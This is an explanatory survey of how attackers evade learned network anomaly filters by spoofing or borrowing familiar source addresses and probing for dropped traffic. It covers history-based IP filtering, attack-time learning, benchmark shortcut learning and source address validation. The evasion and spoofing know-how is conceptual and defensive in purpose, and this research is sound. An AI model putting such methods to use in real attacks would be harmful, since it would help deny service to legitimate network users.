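# How attackers evade learned network anomaly detectors by forging source identities and probing the model

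## Learned traffic detectors and the attacker who tests them

A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and flags what looks like an attack. Older systems compare traffic with a list of known attacks. Many newer ones learn from recorded traffic, and some of these learn only what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever departs from it. Anyone who can send traffic to such a detector can test it by sending something, looking for signs that it got through, then changing the traffic or the identity it is sent under and trying again. Senders can change the identity because, on the internet, they fill in the return address themselves. An attacker can try many forged or borrowed identities and keep using the ones that pass.

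### Packets, addresses and flows

Computers exchange data over the internet in packets, small blocks of data with a header that carries the IP addresses of the source and the destination. An IP address is a number that marks a point of connection to the network. Neighbouring addresses usually belong to the same organisation or provider and share their leading digits, called the prefix. Routers normally forward a packet by its destination address. The receiver replies to the source address, which the sending machine writes. Writing in an address that belongs to someone else is called spoofing. Some network operators check for spoofed packets and drop them, so a forger can't use every address from every network.

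The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries much of the world's web and mail traffic, is another obstacle to forging source addresses. Under its current standard, Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, a connection opens with a three-packet handshake. The client asks to connect, the server replies with a starting number, and the client acknowledges that number. The server sends its reply to the source address on the first packet, so if the sender forged that address, the reply goes elsewhere and the connection normally never opens. Forged packets can still arrive in huge quantities, as in floods meant to exhaust a server, but an attacker who needs two-way communication has to use an address where they can receive replies, such as that of a hijacked home router.

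Detectors often work on flows instead of single packets. A flow is the set of packets that two endpoints exchange in one conversation, summarised as one record that includes how long it lasted and how many bytes went each way. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that encryption hides the contents of packets and that reading every packet takes a great deal of computing, while flow records need little storage or processing. Each measured property that a detector takes as input is called a feature. Features can include packet length and the source identity, which is whatever the detector uses to identify the sender, usually the source address or its prefix and sometimes an account.

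### Three ways to detect an attack

A signature-based detector, such as Snort or Suricata, matches traffic against rules people have written for known attacks. It raises few false alarms but misses attacks nobody has written a rule for (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2025, *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*).

Supervised classification replaces the rules with examples. Someone labels a large body of recorded traffic as benign or malicious, and a training algorithm finds a boundary between the two. Labeling takes a lot of work, and the labels go out of date.

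An anomaly detector needs no labelled attacks. It models normal traffic and scores new traffic by its distance from that model, which gives it some chance of catching an attack that nobody has seen before. But it raises false alarms whenever legitimate behaviour changes, a weakness that Liu, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) also list in *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*. And if an attack was already under way when the operator recorded the "normal" traffic, the model will count that attack as normal.

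Published accuracy figures for learned detectors should be discounted somewhat. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, retrained common supervised classifiers on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used set of labelled flows. Under the usual random split into training and test data, the best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.997 out of 1. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A random split puts flows from the same attack on both sides, so the test partly measures memorization. When Campos held out whole attack campaigns instead, the best score fell to 0.596, and the classifier missed more than half of the attack flows. The same strict test gave 0.949 on a version of the dataset with corrected labels and flow records, so errors in the original data probably explain much of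 the drop. Even so, a detector that misses many attacks before anyone tries to fool it is a poor baseline for measuring evasion.

A passive detector raises an alert for a person to read and lets the traffic continue to its destination. A filter acts on the verdict immediately by dropping or admitting the traffic. This difference matters as much as the detection method, because a sender can often notice a dropped connection but can rarely see an alert.

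### Two kinds of error

A detector can fail by letting attack traffic through, which is a false accept, or by flagging or dropping legitimate traffic, which is a false reject. Researchers mostly call these false negatives and false positives, respectively.

A low false-reject rate can still make a detector useless, because nearly all traffic is legitimate. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the example of a small site with a few tens of workstations. Its logs hold about 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the detector catches both but wrongly flags one legitimate event in a thousand, it raises about 100 false alarms a day. Only roughly 2% of its alarms are then real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to read them. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the false-reject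 rate has to fall to one in 100,000. The detection rate matters much less. At that false-reject rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them lowers the share of real alarms only from about 67% to 58%.

Axelsson assumed his rates of intrusion, but later measurements show the same problem. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports results for a deliberately simple detector on four datasets. On one dataset, 97.6% of its alarms were correct, at a false-reject rate of 0.9%. On traffic from a campus network, 17.8% of its alarms were correct.

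When attacks make up most of the traffic, as they can during a flood, almost any alarm is correct, so the share of correct alarms is no longer informative. In another of the four datasets, attacks made up more than 97% of the test period, and the simple detector flagged 59% of the benign events. Used as a filter, it would have cut off most of the legitimate users, yet nearly everything it dropped could still have been hostile. The relevant measure for a filter is therefore the share of legitimate traffic it drops.

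Most detectors give traffic a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it counts as an attack. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate customer traffic, and flagging everything would make the network useless. The operator therefore chooses a threshold that lets some attack traffic through, and the attacker tries to find out which traffic that is.

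### The attacker

Researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Five things about the attacker matter when the attack uses forged identities and probing.

The attacker usually wants a false accept, where the detector lets malicious traffic through. An intruder may need only one conversation to get through, while someone flooding a server needs a large part of the flood to arrive. An attacker may instead want the filter to turn away legitimate users, which denies them service without a flood. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls causing false accepts an integrity violation and blocking legitimate users an availability breakdown.

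The standard terms classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and parameters. A black-box attacker sees none of the internals and at most the verdicts. An attacker in the grey area between them might know which features the detector uses but not how it weighs them. Apruzzese and colleagues think that real attackers usually fall in this grey area. Getting at the model would mean breaking into one of the best-protected machines on the network, but an expert can guess some of the features because network detectors all work from packets or flow records.

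General treatments leave out control over the source identity. Apruzzese and colleagues rate an attacker's power over five things: the training data, the feature set, the model, the feedback, and whether the attacker alters real traffic or only the numbers computed from it. Neither these five nor NIST's six attacker capabilities include a separate entry for sending under another name. Forging a source address could be classed as altering the input, but it has different limits. An attacker can make a packet longer at will, whereas their ability to use a given source address depends on where they are, what the networks along the way check, and whether a reply has to come back. Apruzzese and colleagues also assume that the attacker already controls a machine inside the monitored network, while someone forging source addresses typically sends from outside it.

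An attacker who tests a detector also needs feedback, meaning anything the sender can observe that depends on the verdict. The literature looks divided on whether attackers can get it. Liu and colleagues write that attackers can adapt after observing or probing a detection system. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, write that outsiders can neither reach nor query these detectors. Most of the disagreement disappears when we consider what the detector is connected to. A passive detector sends alerts to an administrator's console, so the sender learns nothing unless someone reacts. A filter drops traffic, which reveals its verdicts to a sender who can notice the drops. An attacker who relies on testing the detector is therefore mainly a threat to filters.

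The last dimension is the number of probes, the pieces of traffic sent to learn how the detector treats them. NIST reports that recent black-box methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries, but that figure covers machine-learning models in general, many of which can be queried through an ordinary interface. On a network, each probe is suspicious traffic that other defences may catch. Apruzzese and colleagues expect a careful attacker to send few probes and spread them over days or weeks, which takes more effort and leaves more time for someone to notice. They rank the attacker who gets no feedback as the most realistic. They acknowledge that a system that blocks traffic can give an attacker partial knowledge, though gaining it takes a longer campaign and is more likely to raise an alarm.

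### Evasion and poisoning

An attacker can use these powers during or after the detector's training. Evasion means finding attack traffic that a trained detector classifies as normal, without changing the model. Poisoning means corrupting the detector through the traffic it learns from, which moves its boundary between normal and anomalous traffic.

Poisoning the training data can do more damage but is harder to arrange. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues in which added training samples cut detectors' accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%. The attacker could read the whole training set and add to it, which Apruzzese and colleagues judge unrealistic, and the training data were old even then. If the operator periodically retrains the detector on fresh traffic, an attacker can also send traffic in the hope that it ends up in the training set. Apruzzese and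 colleagues call this unfeasible without read access to that set, because the attacker can't be sure which samples the operator will use.

That objection is strong for a detector that engineers retrain every few months on selected data. It is much weaker for an adaptive filter, which updates its model during an attack and may learn from whatever traffic is arriving. A probe that gets past such a filter may also become training data, which blurs the line between evasion and poisoning.

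### How much of the threat anyone has tested

Very few studies combine all of this. Apruzzese and colleagues tabulated the attacks on learned network detectors published up to March 2021. Most were evasion attacks, and a minority involved poisoning. Many gave the attacker full knowledge of the model or unlimited queries. A handful limited queries, and few altered real traffic instead of the feature values computed from it. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, found that most research was still white-box and that many black-box studies assumed unrestricted access to the detector's verdicts.

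Newer work mostly follows the same pattern. In their 2025 study, elShehaby and Matrawy trained neural networks of one to five hidden layers on labelled flows, then shifted the feature values with full knowledge of each model but without sending any traffic. At the largest shift they tried, the detection rate fell from 100% to 70% for the shallowest network and from 99.9% to zero for the deepest. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) takes the same approach for its neural networks and describes working on feature values as standard protocol. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, interpret such results more cautiously, as weaknesses of the model that need not correspond to traffic anyone could send. *BARS* (2026), a study on reducing false alarms, instead assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt, on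 the grounds that most malicious traffic in practice belongs to known families.

It is reasonable to test a model against an attacker with full knowledge, because a model that withstands this attacker will also withstand one who knows less. The test therefore gives an upper bound on the danger. elShehaby and Matrawy make this argument in their 2026 study, where they call their own threat model "intentionally generous" to the attacker. However, a model that fails the test may still be safe from anything an attacker could really send.

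It also fails to cover forged identities. These tests allow small changes to numerical features, which rules out replacing one source prefix with another. Several of the studies have no source feature to replace. Campos removed address-based features from the data, and elShehaby and Matrawy's 2026 study withholds raw addresses from the model, keeping only the destination's region. This is sound practice on a benchmark, because a classifier could otherwise score well by memorising the addresses of the machines used to simulate attacks. But a detector with no source feature can't be fooled by a false source, so its robustness figures are a poor guide to the robustness of a filter that does judge by source.

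The evidence on forging and probing therefore has to come from several lines of work, each covering one link in the attack. For the attack to work, the detector must have learned to treat traffic from some sources as less suspicious. The attacker must be able to send traffic under one of those identities, get it past network operators' checks, and get some sign of the detector's verdict. Keeping only the traffic that passed must then improve the attacker's odds enough to justify the probing. A filter that keeps learning during the attack may raise or lower those odds. An attacker who can't change the source may be able to disguise the traffic instead. The remaining questions are what people have seen in real networks, which defences against probing researchers have measured, and how much of the whole threat the evidence supports.

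## How detectors learn to judge traffic by its source

A flooded server has to reject some traffic, and the contents of the packets may not help much in choosing which. An attacker can overload an online shop by requesting its pages, as customers do. The sources of the traffic, however, often change during a flood. Many servers receive traffic from much the same networks week after week, while a flood can bring in thousands of machines that have never connected before. A filter that has recorded the usual sources can prioritise their traffic when capacity runs short.

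### Remembering the regulars

*Protection from distributed denial of service attacks using history-based IP filtering* (Peng, Leckie and Ramamohanarao, 2003) proposed the simplest version of this idea. The router at the edge of the protected network keeps a history of the legitimate addresses it has seen and, when overloaded, uses it to decide which packets to admit. At other times the history has no effect, so newcomers can reach the server as usual.

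Single addresses are an unreliable way to identify returning visitors, because the same person may have a different address tomorrow. Most later filters therefore group addresses by prefix. An address in IPv4, the older and still common version of the internet protocol, has 32 bits. A /24 prefix fixes the first 24 bits and covers 256 addresses, while a /16 prefix covers 65,536. Larger groups let the filter recognise more returning visitors, but they also let in more strangers who share a prefix with those visitors.

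A history can also record how much traffic each prefix normally sends. *Bayes Optimal DDoS Mitigation by Adaptive History-Based IP Filtering* (Goldstein, Lampert and colleagues, 2008) derives a filtering rule from that information. It assigns a penalty of 1 to rejecting a legitimate request and no penalty to admitting an attack request, provided the server still has room. A filter's expected penalty is then proportional to the sum of P(x | legitimate), the prefix's share of normal requests, over every prefix x that it rejects. So the filter should reject the prefixes with the smallest normal shares, and only as many as it must to keep the server running. In practice, it raises a threshold on the normal share as the load grows and lowers it as the load falls. With the threshold just above zero, the filter admits any prefix that has appeared before, which is roughly the method of Peng and colleagues.

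Goldstein and colleagues tested both versions on 100 days of logs from each of two websites, training on the first 90 days. They simulated a flood from 100,000 machines sending 40,000 requests a second, far more than either site could handle. On the larger site, dropping requests at random would have lost 92.5% of the legitimate ones. Plain history filtering still lost 82.5%, but ranking prefixes by their normal share cut the loss to 14.8%. On the smaller site, the ranking reduced the loss from 68.4% to 46.5%.

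Plain history did badly because it let in too much of the attack. The larger site had received traffic from almost 1.3 million addresses in 200 countries, so after 90 days a random address had a fair chance of sharing a prefix with some past visitor. Counting visits fixes this because a single chance appearance is no longer enough for a prefix to be accepted.

However, ranking prefixes by normal share alone is "optimal", as the title of Goldstein and colleagues' paper puts it, provided that the attack is spread evenly over the address space. They simulated such an attack because they lacked data on real ones. If attack traffic comes from a prefix that many customers also use, the filter admits it before all other traffic.

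### One recorded attack, four filters

*An Empirical Analysis of Target-Resident DoS Filters* (Collins and Reiter, 2004) uses real attack data, which most researchers lacked. The data are flow records from the border routers of a network of more than a million hosts. During collection, someone flooded one of the network's web servers for six hours. The surviving records cover about 688 million packets from 3,102 source addresses, none of which had sent the server traffic before. The addresses were probably genuine, because they were all in parts of the address space that were in use, and the port numbers for each address rose steadily, as they would if a single machine were sending the packets.

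They used this attack to compare four filters that sit at or near the target:

- Static clusters group source addresses by a prefix of fixed length, either /8, /16 or /24.
- Network-aware clusters use the prefixes in internet routing tables, which follow the boundaries between real networks more closely.
- Hop-count filtering checks whether a packet has travelled the distance that its claimed source would imply.
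- Path identifiers rely on marks that routers write into each packet along its route, so they require changes to the routers.

The cluster filters learned from thirteen days of normal traffic. During the attack, they admitted packets from "common" clusters, meaning the smallest set of clusters that had supplied a chosen percentage of the normal packets. Raising that percentage admits more customers and more attackers. Collins and Reiter repeated the test with normal traffic from ten web servers, including the one that was attacked, and averaged the results. To test the path-identifier and hop-count filters, they also had to borrow 26 sets of measured internet routes. These included only about 5% of the attacking addresses on average, so the results for those two filters are based on a small part of the attack.

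Collins and Reiter simulated the spoofed version of the attack, assuming that each attacking machine picked a new source address uniformly at random for every packet. Against that traffic, /16 clusters and path identifiers offered the best trade-offs between false accepts and false rejects, and network-aware clusters performed much like the /16 ones. They suggest that the clusters succeeded because random addresses are distributed very differently from those of a server's normal visitors, so a filter can pick them out by address alone. That explanation does not apply to a forger who picks addresses resembling the normal visitors', a case the experiment did not test.

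The /24 clusters stopped nearly all the attack traffic, spoofed or not, because attack addresses almost never fell inside a common /24. But they also rejected legitimate traffic, because a new customer from an unseen block looks just like an attacker. In thirteen days the attacked server received traffic from at most 160,000 of the roughly 8 million /24 blocks in use, about 2%, and thousands of new ones were still appearing every day. Collins and Reiter estimate that a server with this much traffic would need well over a year to see even half. Hop-count filtering, which also needs a record for each /24, dropped traffic from roughly a quarter of normal addresses even at its most tolerant setting.

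For the unspoofed attack, the choice of training data mattered more than the choice of filter. Collins and Reiter distinguish "normalcy learning", from legitimate traffic alone, from "attacker learning", from both legitimate traffic and labelled attack packets. When they gave the cluster filters labelled attack traffic and had them block the clusters it came from, false rejects fell sharply. The improvement was greatest for the /24 clusters, since attackers and customers rarely shared one. A filter trained this way can admit traffic from a source it has never seen, because it blocks only clusters that sent attack traffic in its training data.

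To label packets, however, attacker learning needs a way to tell attack packets from legitimate ones, and as Collins and Reiter point out, anything that can do this has already partly solved the filtering problem. Attacker learning also assumes that attackers keep the addresses under which the filter first saw them, but a sender who can forge addresses doesn't have to keep them.

These results all come from a single attack, and Collins and Reiter warn against reading too much into the differences between filters. Their measure of false rejects also counts addresses, so a customer who visits once counts the same as one who visits a thousand times. The share of legitimate traffic lost could be quite different from the share of legitimate addresses rejected.

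### The same idea on ten more attacks

That difference is large for one kind of server. *Defending Root DNS Servers against DDoS Using Layered Defenses* (Rizvi, Mirkovic and colleagues, 2023) studied B-root, one of the thirteen root servers of the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. Its visitors are mostly resolvers, which look up names on behalf of many users. Rizvi and colleagues built an allow-list from two hours of traffic and expected it to miss about 60% of the distinct sources that would appear over a day. But the missing sources send very little. Even a list built from 20 minutes of traffic included the senders of more than 90% of the day's later queries. A web shop's traffic is probably less concentrated among a few sources, so this figure may not hold for other servers.

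Rizvi and colleagues then replayed ten real attacks on B-root from 2015 to 2021. They measured how much of the time each filter, working alone, kept the server's load at an acceptable level. In six of the attacks, the allow-list did this at least 93% of the time at every affected site. In the other four, it had almost no effect. The allow-list never dropped more than 1.8% of legitimate queries.

Three of the four failures occurred during attacks in 2017 that did not use spoofing. Each attack involved around 50,000 resolvers, and enough of the traffic came from resolvers already on the list to keep the server overloaded. A filter that checks only whether it has seen a sender before cannot stop attack traffic from a known sender. Another filter, which compared each resolver's query rate with its own past rate, controlled the load more than 90% of the time in those three attacks.

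Attackers can also forge familiar addresses. During parts of one 2015 attack, the flood used the source addresses of resolvers already known to B-root, and the allow-list had to be combined with hop-count filtering. An address history alone stops random forgeries quite well, but it is poor protection against anyone who sends traffic from a regular client or forges its address.

### Learning from the attack as well

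A filter could do better if it also had information about the attack, but nobody has time to label packets during a flood. *Filtering DDoS Attacks from Unlabeled Network Traffic Data Using Online Deep Learning* (Tann, Tan and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that works without labels. Traffic during an attack mixes legitimate and malicious requests, so the filter models both normal traffic and the mixture. Requests that are unusually common in the mixture compared with normal traffic are probably part of the attack.

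Their main filter works in stages. Before any attack, a neural network learns to predict sequences of packets between one source and one destination, using features such as packet length and TCP flags. It thereby estimates P_n(x), the probability of seeing the sequence x in normal traffic. When an attack begins, another network of the same design learns P_d(x), the probability of seeing x in the current mixture. It takes over part of what the normal-traffic network has learned, which makes it quick enough to update every minute. The filter ranks requests by

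P_n(x) / P_d(x)

and rejects those with the lowest ratios. The output is a blacklist of source addresses, which a firewall can apply much faster than it could run a neural network on every request.

In this design, the filter uses the source address to group packets and to choose which sources to block, but the networks never receive the address as an input. They classify traffic by its behaviour, and the filter stores the result under the source address. The history filters instead use the address itself as evidence.

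Tann and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that a request is part of the attack. Write α for the share of requests in the mixture that are malicious. Their formula is

1 / (1 + ((1 − α) / α) × P_n(x) / P_d(x)).

This would be correct if P_d described attack traffic alone. But the network behind P_d learns from the whole mixture, legitimate requests included. The legitimate requests that look like x make up (1 − α) × P_n(x) of the mixture, so Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack as

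1 − (1 − α) × P_n(x) / P_d(x).

The two formulas give different probabilities, but in both the probability falls as P_n/P_d rises, so they rank requests in the same order. A small example shows this, using groups of sources in place of sequences of packets. Suppose half the traffic is attack traffic, and the attack and normal traffic are divided among three groups of sources as follows.

| Source group | Share of normal traffic (P_n) | Share of attack traffic | Share of mixture (P_d) | P_n/P_d | Attack probability, Bayes' rule | Attack probability, printed formula |
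|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.71 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The filter blocks group C first because it has the lowest ratio. This removes 45% of all traffic, including 80% of the attack and 10% of the legitimate requests. The printed formula overstates how suspicious group A is by more than a factor of two. That doesn't matter for a filter that only ranks groups, but it could if an operator blocked everything above a fixed probability.

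In this example, a filter that looked only at normal shares would also have blocked C first. If the attack shares of A and C were swapped, so that the attack came mainly through A, that filter would still block A last, because A's normal share hasn't changed. But 57% of the traffic from A would now be hostile. A's ratio P_n/P_d would drop to 0.86, the lowest of the three, and a filter that ranks by this ratio would block A first. Learning during the attack removes the condition that the normal-only ranking depended on. It also means that senders supply some of the data the filter learns to judge them by.

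### How much attack-time learning helped

Tann and colleagues tested their filter on three floods. Two of them, HULK and LOIC, are named after the attack programs that produced them and come from CIC-IDS2017, the simulated dataset in which Campos found that labelling errors mattered so much. The third is a real attack that CAIDA, an internet research centre, recorded in 2007. The filter rejected half of all requests in each test. The table compares the model of normal traffic alone with the filter that also learned during the attack, updating every minute.

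| Attack | Accuracy, normal traffic only | Accuracy, with attack-time learning | Legitimate requests dropped, normal traffic only | Legitimate requests dropped, with attack-time learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HULK | 59.0% | 80.9% | 38.4% | 10.3% |
| LOIC | 32.6% | 93.3% | 70.0% | 0.5% |
| CAIDA 2007 | 60.1% | 69.4% | 26.4% | 2.5% |

The rise on LOIC from 33% to 93% is the most striking result, but part of it comes from the normal-only model's poor score. Rejecting half the requests at random would have scored about 50%, so that model did worse than chance, on the whole rating the attack as more normal than the real users. It was also trained on less than an hour of normal traffic, compared with the thirteen days that Collins and Reiter allowed. A better-trained model of normal traffic might have narrowed the gap.

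Rejecting exactly half the traffic also limits accuracy. Attack requests made up 56% of the LOIC test, so even a perfect ranking would have let some through and scored about 93.7%. The filter almost reached that limit. On the CAIDA attack, where 80% of the requests were malicious, the limit is about 70%, and the filter scored 69.4%. In all three cases, attack-time learning also greatly reduced the share of legitimate requests dropped, which matters more for a filter than accuracy.

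Tann and colleagues built another filter that does not use the probabilities. It first treats all traffic that arrives during the attack as malicious and trains a classifier to separate it from normal-day traffic. It then keeps the 40% that looks most like an attack, retrains on that, and repeats. They report that this version does better overall, though it takes roughly three to five times as long to train and depends on a reasonable guess at α. However, the two filters' accuracy scores on HULK and LOIC are not comparable. The accuracy, precision and recall reported for this classifier on those attacks are consistent only if about 27% of its test requests were malicious, but the test sets they describe were 61% and 56% malicious.

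They also limit their claims to large floods. An attack that sends little traffic barely changes the mixture, so P_d stays close to P_n and the ratio does not reveal the attack.

### Source profiles in commercial services

Commercial services make similar comparisons. According to Google Cloud's *Adaptive Protection overview*, the service learns a baseline for each protected application over at least an hour. When it suspects a flood, it lists the attributes that seem to characterise the attack, which can include client addresses and regions. For each value, it gives the share of suspected attack traffic, the share of baseline traffic, and the likelihood that a matching request is malicious. In Google's sample alert, a region that supplies 30% of the attack traffic and 10% of the baseline has a likelihood of 0.64, while a region that supplies 20% of the attack traffic and 30% of the baseline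 has a likelihood of 0.25. The service also proposes a blocking rule, and operators can set such rules to take effect automatically.

Cloudflare's *Adaptive DDoS Protection* describes a profile of traffic rates for every client country and region over the past seven days. By default, its rules only log traffic that departs from the profile, so that customers can review what the rules catch before blocking anything. Neither company publishes error rates in these documents, so the documents are evidence that operators use learned source profiles, but not of how well the profiles work.

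Caution about blocking makes sense because homes, offices and mobile networks often put many devices behind a single public address. *immUNITY* (2026), which describes a defence that blacklists malicious sources in network switches, gives an example from a recorded internet trace. The busiest source address in the trace produced 35,697 benign flows and 58 that a monitoring tool labelled as address scans, in which someone searches a network for machines to attack. Blocking that address would have stopped more than 600 benign flows for every scan.

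### When the address gives the answer away

A history filter is designed to judge traffic by its source address. A model can also learn to do this by accident, when researchers leave the addresses in a benchmark and the model memorises the machines that simulated the attacks.

*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) reports an extreme case in a new benchmark of 3.6 million flows from a network of smart devices. In six of its seven attack categories, a single machine sent 677,429 of the 680,865 attack flows (99.5%). In the remaining category, the attacker secretly diverted other devices' traffic through its own machine. There, 63% of the flows labelled as attacks carried the victims' addresses, so a model that learned those addresses would flag the victims' traffic as malicious.

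This makes it easy for models to memorise addresses, but the experiments provide less evidence that they did. Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model, tested them on unseen recordings, and scored each by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for benign and attack traffic. Removing the six features that identify machines (the network and hardware addresses) barely changed the scores. LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, went from 88.4% to 88.1%, and none of the other models lost more than about half a point. Such small differences mean very little, because the scores varied by more than six points depending on which recordings were in the test set.

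Scores rose when Roy and Minu also removed port numbers and application details, leaving only measures of behaviour such as timing and volume. LightGBM rose to 92.6%. They conclude that ports and protocol fields had tied the models to the laboratory network. Timestamps were a worse shortcut, because the laboratory ran each type of attack in its own time window. Adding them to the behavioural features raised LightGBM's score to 99.3%.

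Three of the models did stop detecting one type of attack, DNS beaconing, in which infected devices report to their controller through what look like ordinary name lookups. These models caught 27.8% of it with all the features present and none with behaviour alone. Roy and Minu attribute the drop to the loss of the attacker's address. That may be right, since a single beacon looks very much like any other lookup. But the behaviour-only test also removed ports and application details, so it can't show which loss was responsible. Reporting the detection rate for beacons with only the addresses removed would have done much to settle the question.

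Deleting the address column may also fail to hide the source. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) examines a different benchmark, in which separate machines generated the benign and the attack traffic. The time-to-live field, a counter in each packet that every router lowers by one, was enough to tell the machines apart. A model could use it to classify the flows perfectly without learning anything about attacks. Removing that field and the packet-length features did not help, and the model missed 98.5% of the attacks when it was moved to another dataset. It transferred well only after three more features, all related to TCP connections, were removed, which lowered the miss rate to 12.9%.

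A detector can therefore judge traffic by its source even after its designers have removed every address. Forging the address would not fool such a model, because it identifies the sending machine by other traces. An address history or a learned blacklist is more vulnerable to forgery, because it identifies the sender by the address in the packet.

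## Forged source addresses and the checks against them

A filter that favours familiar addresses relies on senders to give their own, but the Internet Protocol cannot make them do so, and nothing in a packet proves that the sender is entitled to use its source address. Backes, Holz and colleagues call this a design flaw in *On the Feasibility of TTL-based Filtering for DRDoS Mitigation*. It would be hard to correct in the middle of the internet, because each router would have to know which source addresses may legitimately arrive on each of its links.

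Some attackers forge source addresses to get around a block on their own addresses. Others do it to carry out reflection attacks, in which they send small requests to many servers under the victim's address, and the servers flood the victim with much larger replies. Backes and colleagues mention one type of time-server request whose reply can be more than 4,500 times its size. Reflection attackers choose the forged address to target a victim, whereas attackers trying to pass a history filter choose one that looks like a regular visitor's. Much of the research on spoofing concerns reflection, but both kinds of attacker need a network that lets packets with forged addresses out.

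### How hard each identity is to assume

| Identity | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|
| Source address on a one-way packet | A network that lets forged packets out |
| Source address in a completed TCP connection | A way to receive or guess what the server sends to that address |
| Existing account | The owner's password or a signed-in session |
| Cryptographic credential | The secret key, or control of a device that holds it |

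Many filters have to rely on the source address written in the packet, which is the weakest evidence of who sent it. Name lookups and time requests usually travel in single packets without a handshake, so the server has only that address to identify the sender. The same is true of the first packet of a TCP connection. A completed handshake is better evidence, because the client has acknowledged the starting number sent to that address. Wang, Jin and Shin, in *Defense Against Spoofed IP Traffic Using Hop-Count Filtering*, note that some operating systems weakened this evidence by using fixed or easily predicted starting numbers, and that choosing the numbers more carefully fixes the problem.

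Accounts and credentials don't depend on the address. To take over an account, an attacker has to steal something from its owner. A cryptographic credential is harder to steal because the owner can prove possession of a key without sending it, though malware on the owner's device may still be able to use it. This ranking applies to impersonating an existing user. If a service lets anyone register, a new account can be easy to create, but it has no history that a filter could count in its favor.

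These stronger identities usually become available too late to help during a flood. A server has to accept a connection and do some work before anyone can sign in, and a filter at the edge of the network is meant to spare the server that work.

### Forged and borrowed addresses

An attacker can also avoid forgery by sending traffic through someone else's machine, such as a hijacked computer or a connection rented from a proxy network. The receiver then sees that machine's real address, so replies reach it, TCP connections open normally, and network operators have no false address to detect. The flood that Collins and Reiter studied probably came from genuine addresses, as did the three attacks on B-root in 2017 that its allow-list failed to stop.

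Borrowing limits the attacker to the addresses of machines they can use. A forger on a network without checks can write any of billions of addresses into a packet, including those of a server's regular visitors, but normally never sees the replies. Forgery therefore lets someone testing a filter try many identities with little effort, but makes it much harder than borrowing does to find out what happened to each one.

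Attackers can combine a forged source address with control of the computer at that address. *Understanding the Efficacy of Deployed Internet Source Address Validation Filtering* (Beverly, Berger and colleagues, 2009) describes spammers who sent mail from one network using the address of a hijacked computer on another. The hijacked computer relayed the mail server's replies to the spammers, so the server saw a normal TCP connection. A completed handshake therefore shows that the sender can get replies sent to an address, but not that the packets came from there. The spammers needed both control of the hijacked computer and a network that let forged packets out.

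### Source address validation

Operators can most easily stop forged packets near their origin. An internet provider knows which addresses it has given a customer, so it can use source address validation to drop packets from that customer that carry any other source address.

*Problem Statement, Gap Analysis, and Requirements for Intra-domain Source Address Validation* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the checks that operators use within their own networks. They wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The most direct check is a list of the prefixes allowed on each link, which someone has to update whenever those prefixes change. To avoid that work, operators can have routers check packets against their forwarding tables, which record the link that leads to each prefix. A strict check accepts a packet only if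 it arrives on the link that the router would use to reach its source address. A loose check accepts it if the router has a route to that address over any link.

The strict check works properly only when traffic comes in by the same route as it goes out, which is often not the case. Qin and colleagues give the example of a customer connected to two of its provider's routers. To balance the load, the customer asks to receive traffic for half of its addresses through one router and the rest through the other. It may still send from any of its addresses through either router, and the strict check then drops legitimate packets that arrive on the wrong link.

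Content delivery networks can cause a similar problem when a server close to the user answers a request but puts the main service's address on the reply. If the provider's routing tables don't connect that address with that server, the strict check drops the reply, and the loose check may too.

Loose checks make fewer such mistakes, but they are almost useless against someone posing as a regular visitor. Any regular visitor to a public server has an address with a route, so a forged copy of that address passes. Loose checks mainly catch addresses that nobody uses on the public internet, which a history filter would probably distrust anyway.

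Checks between networks can also miss forgery within a group of customer networks. *Gap Analysis, Problem Statement, and Requirements for Inter-Domain SAV* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider whose customer is a network with customers of its own. The provider can try to restrict that whole group to the group's addresses, but it can't reliably tell when one member is using another's address unless the networks inside the group also check.

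### Who pays for the checks

A provider that checks outgoing traffic mainly protects other people's networks. It pays for equipment and upkeep and risks dropping its own customers' legitimate packets, yet its servers can still receive forged traffic from any network that doesn't check. Beverly and colleagues note that full protection would require nearly everyone to cooperate, which nobody can enforce. They also report that many providers skip even simple checks because blocking valid traffic by mistake is so damaging.

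An early IETF draft listed "Misaligned Incentive" among the problems to be solved. Li and colleagues therefore ask that any new check between networks give some benefit to the first operators who adopt it, even before everyone else does.

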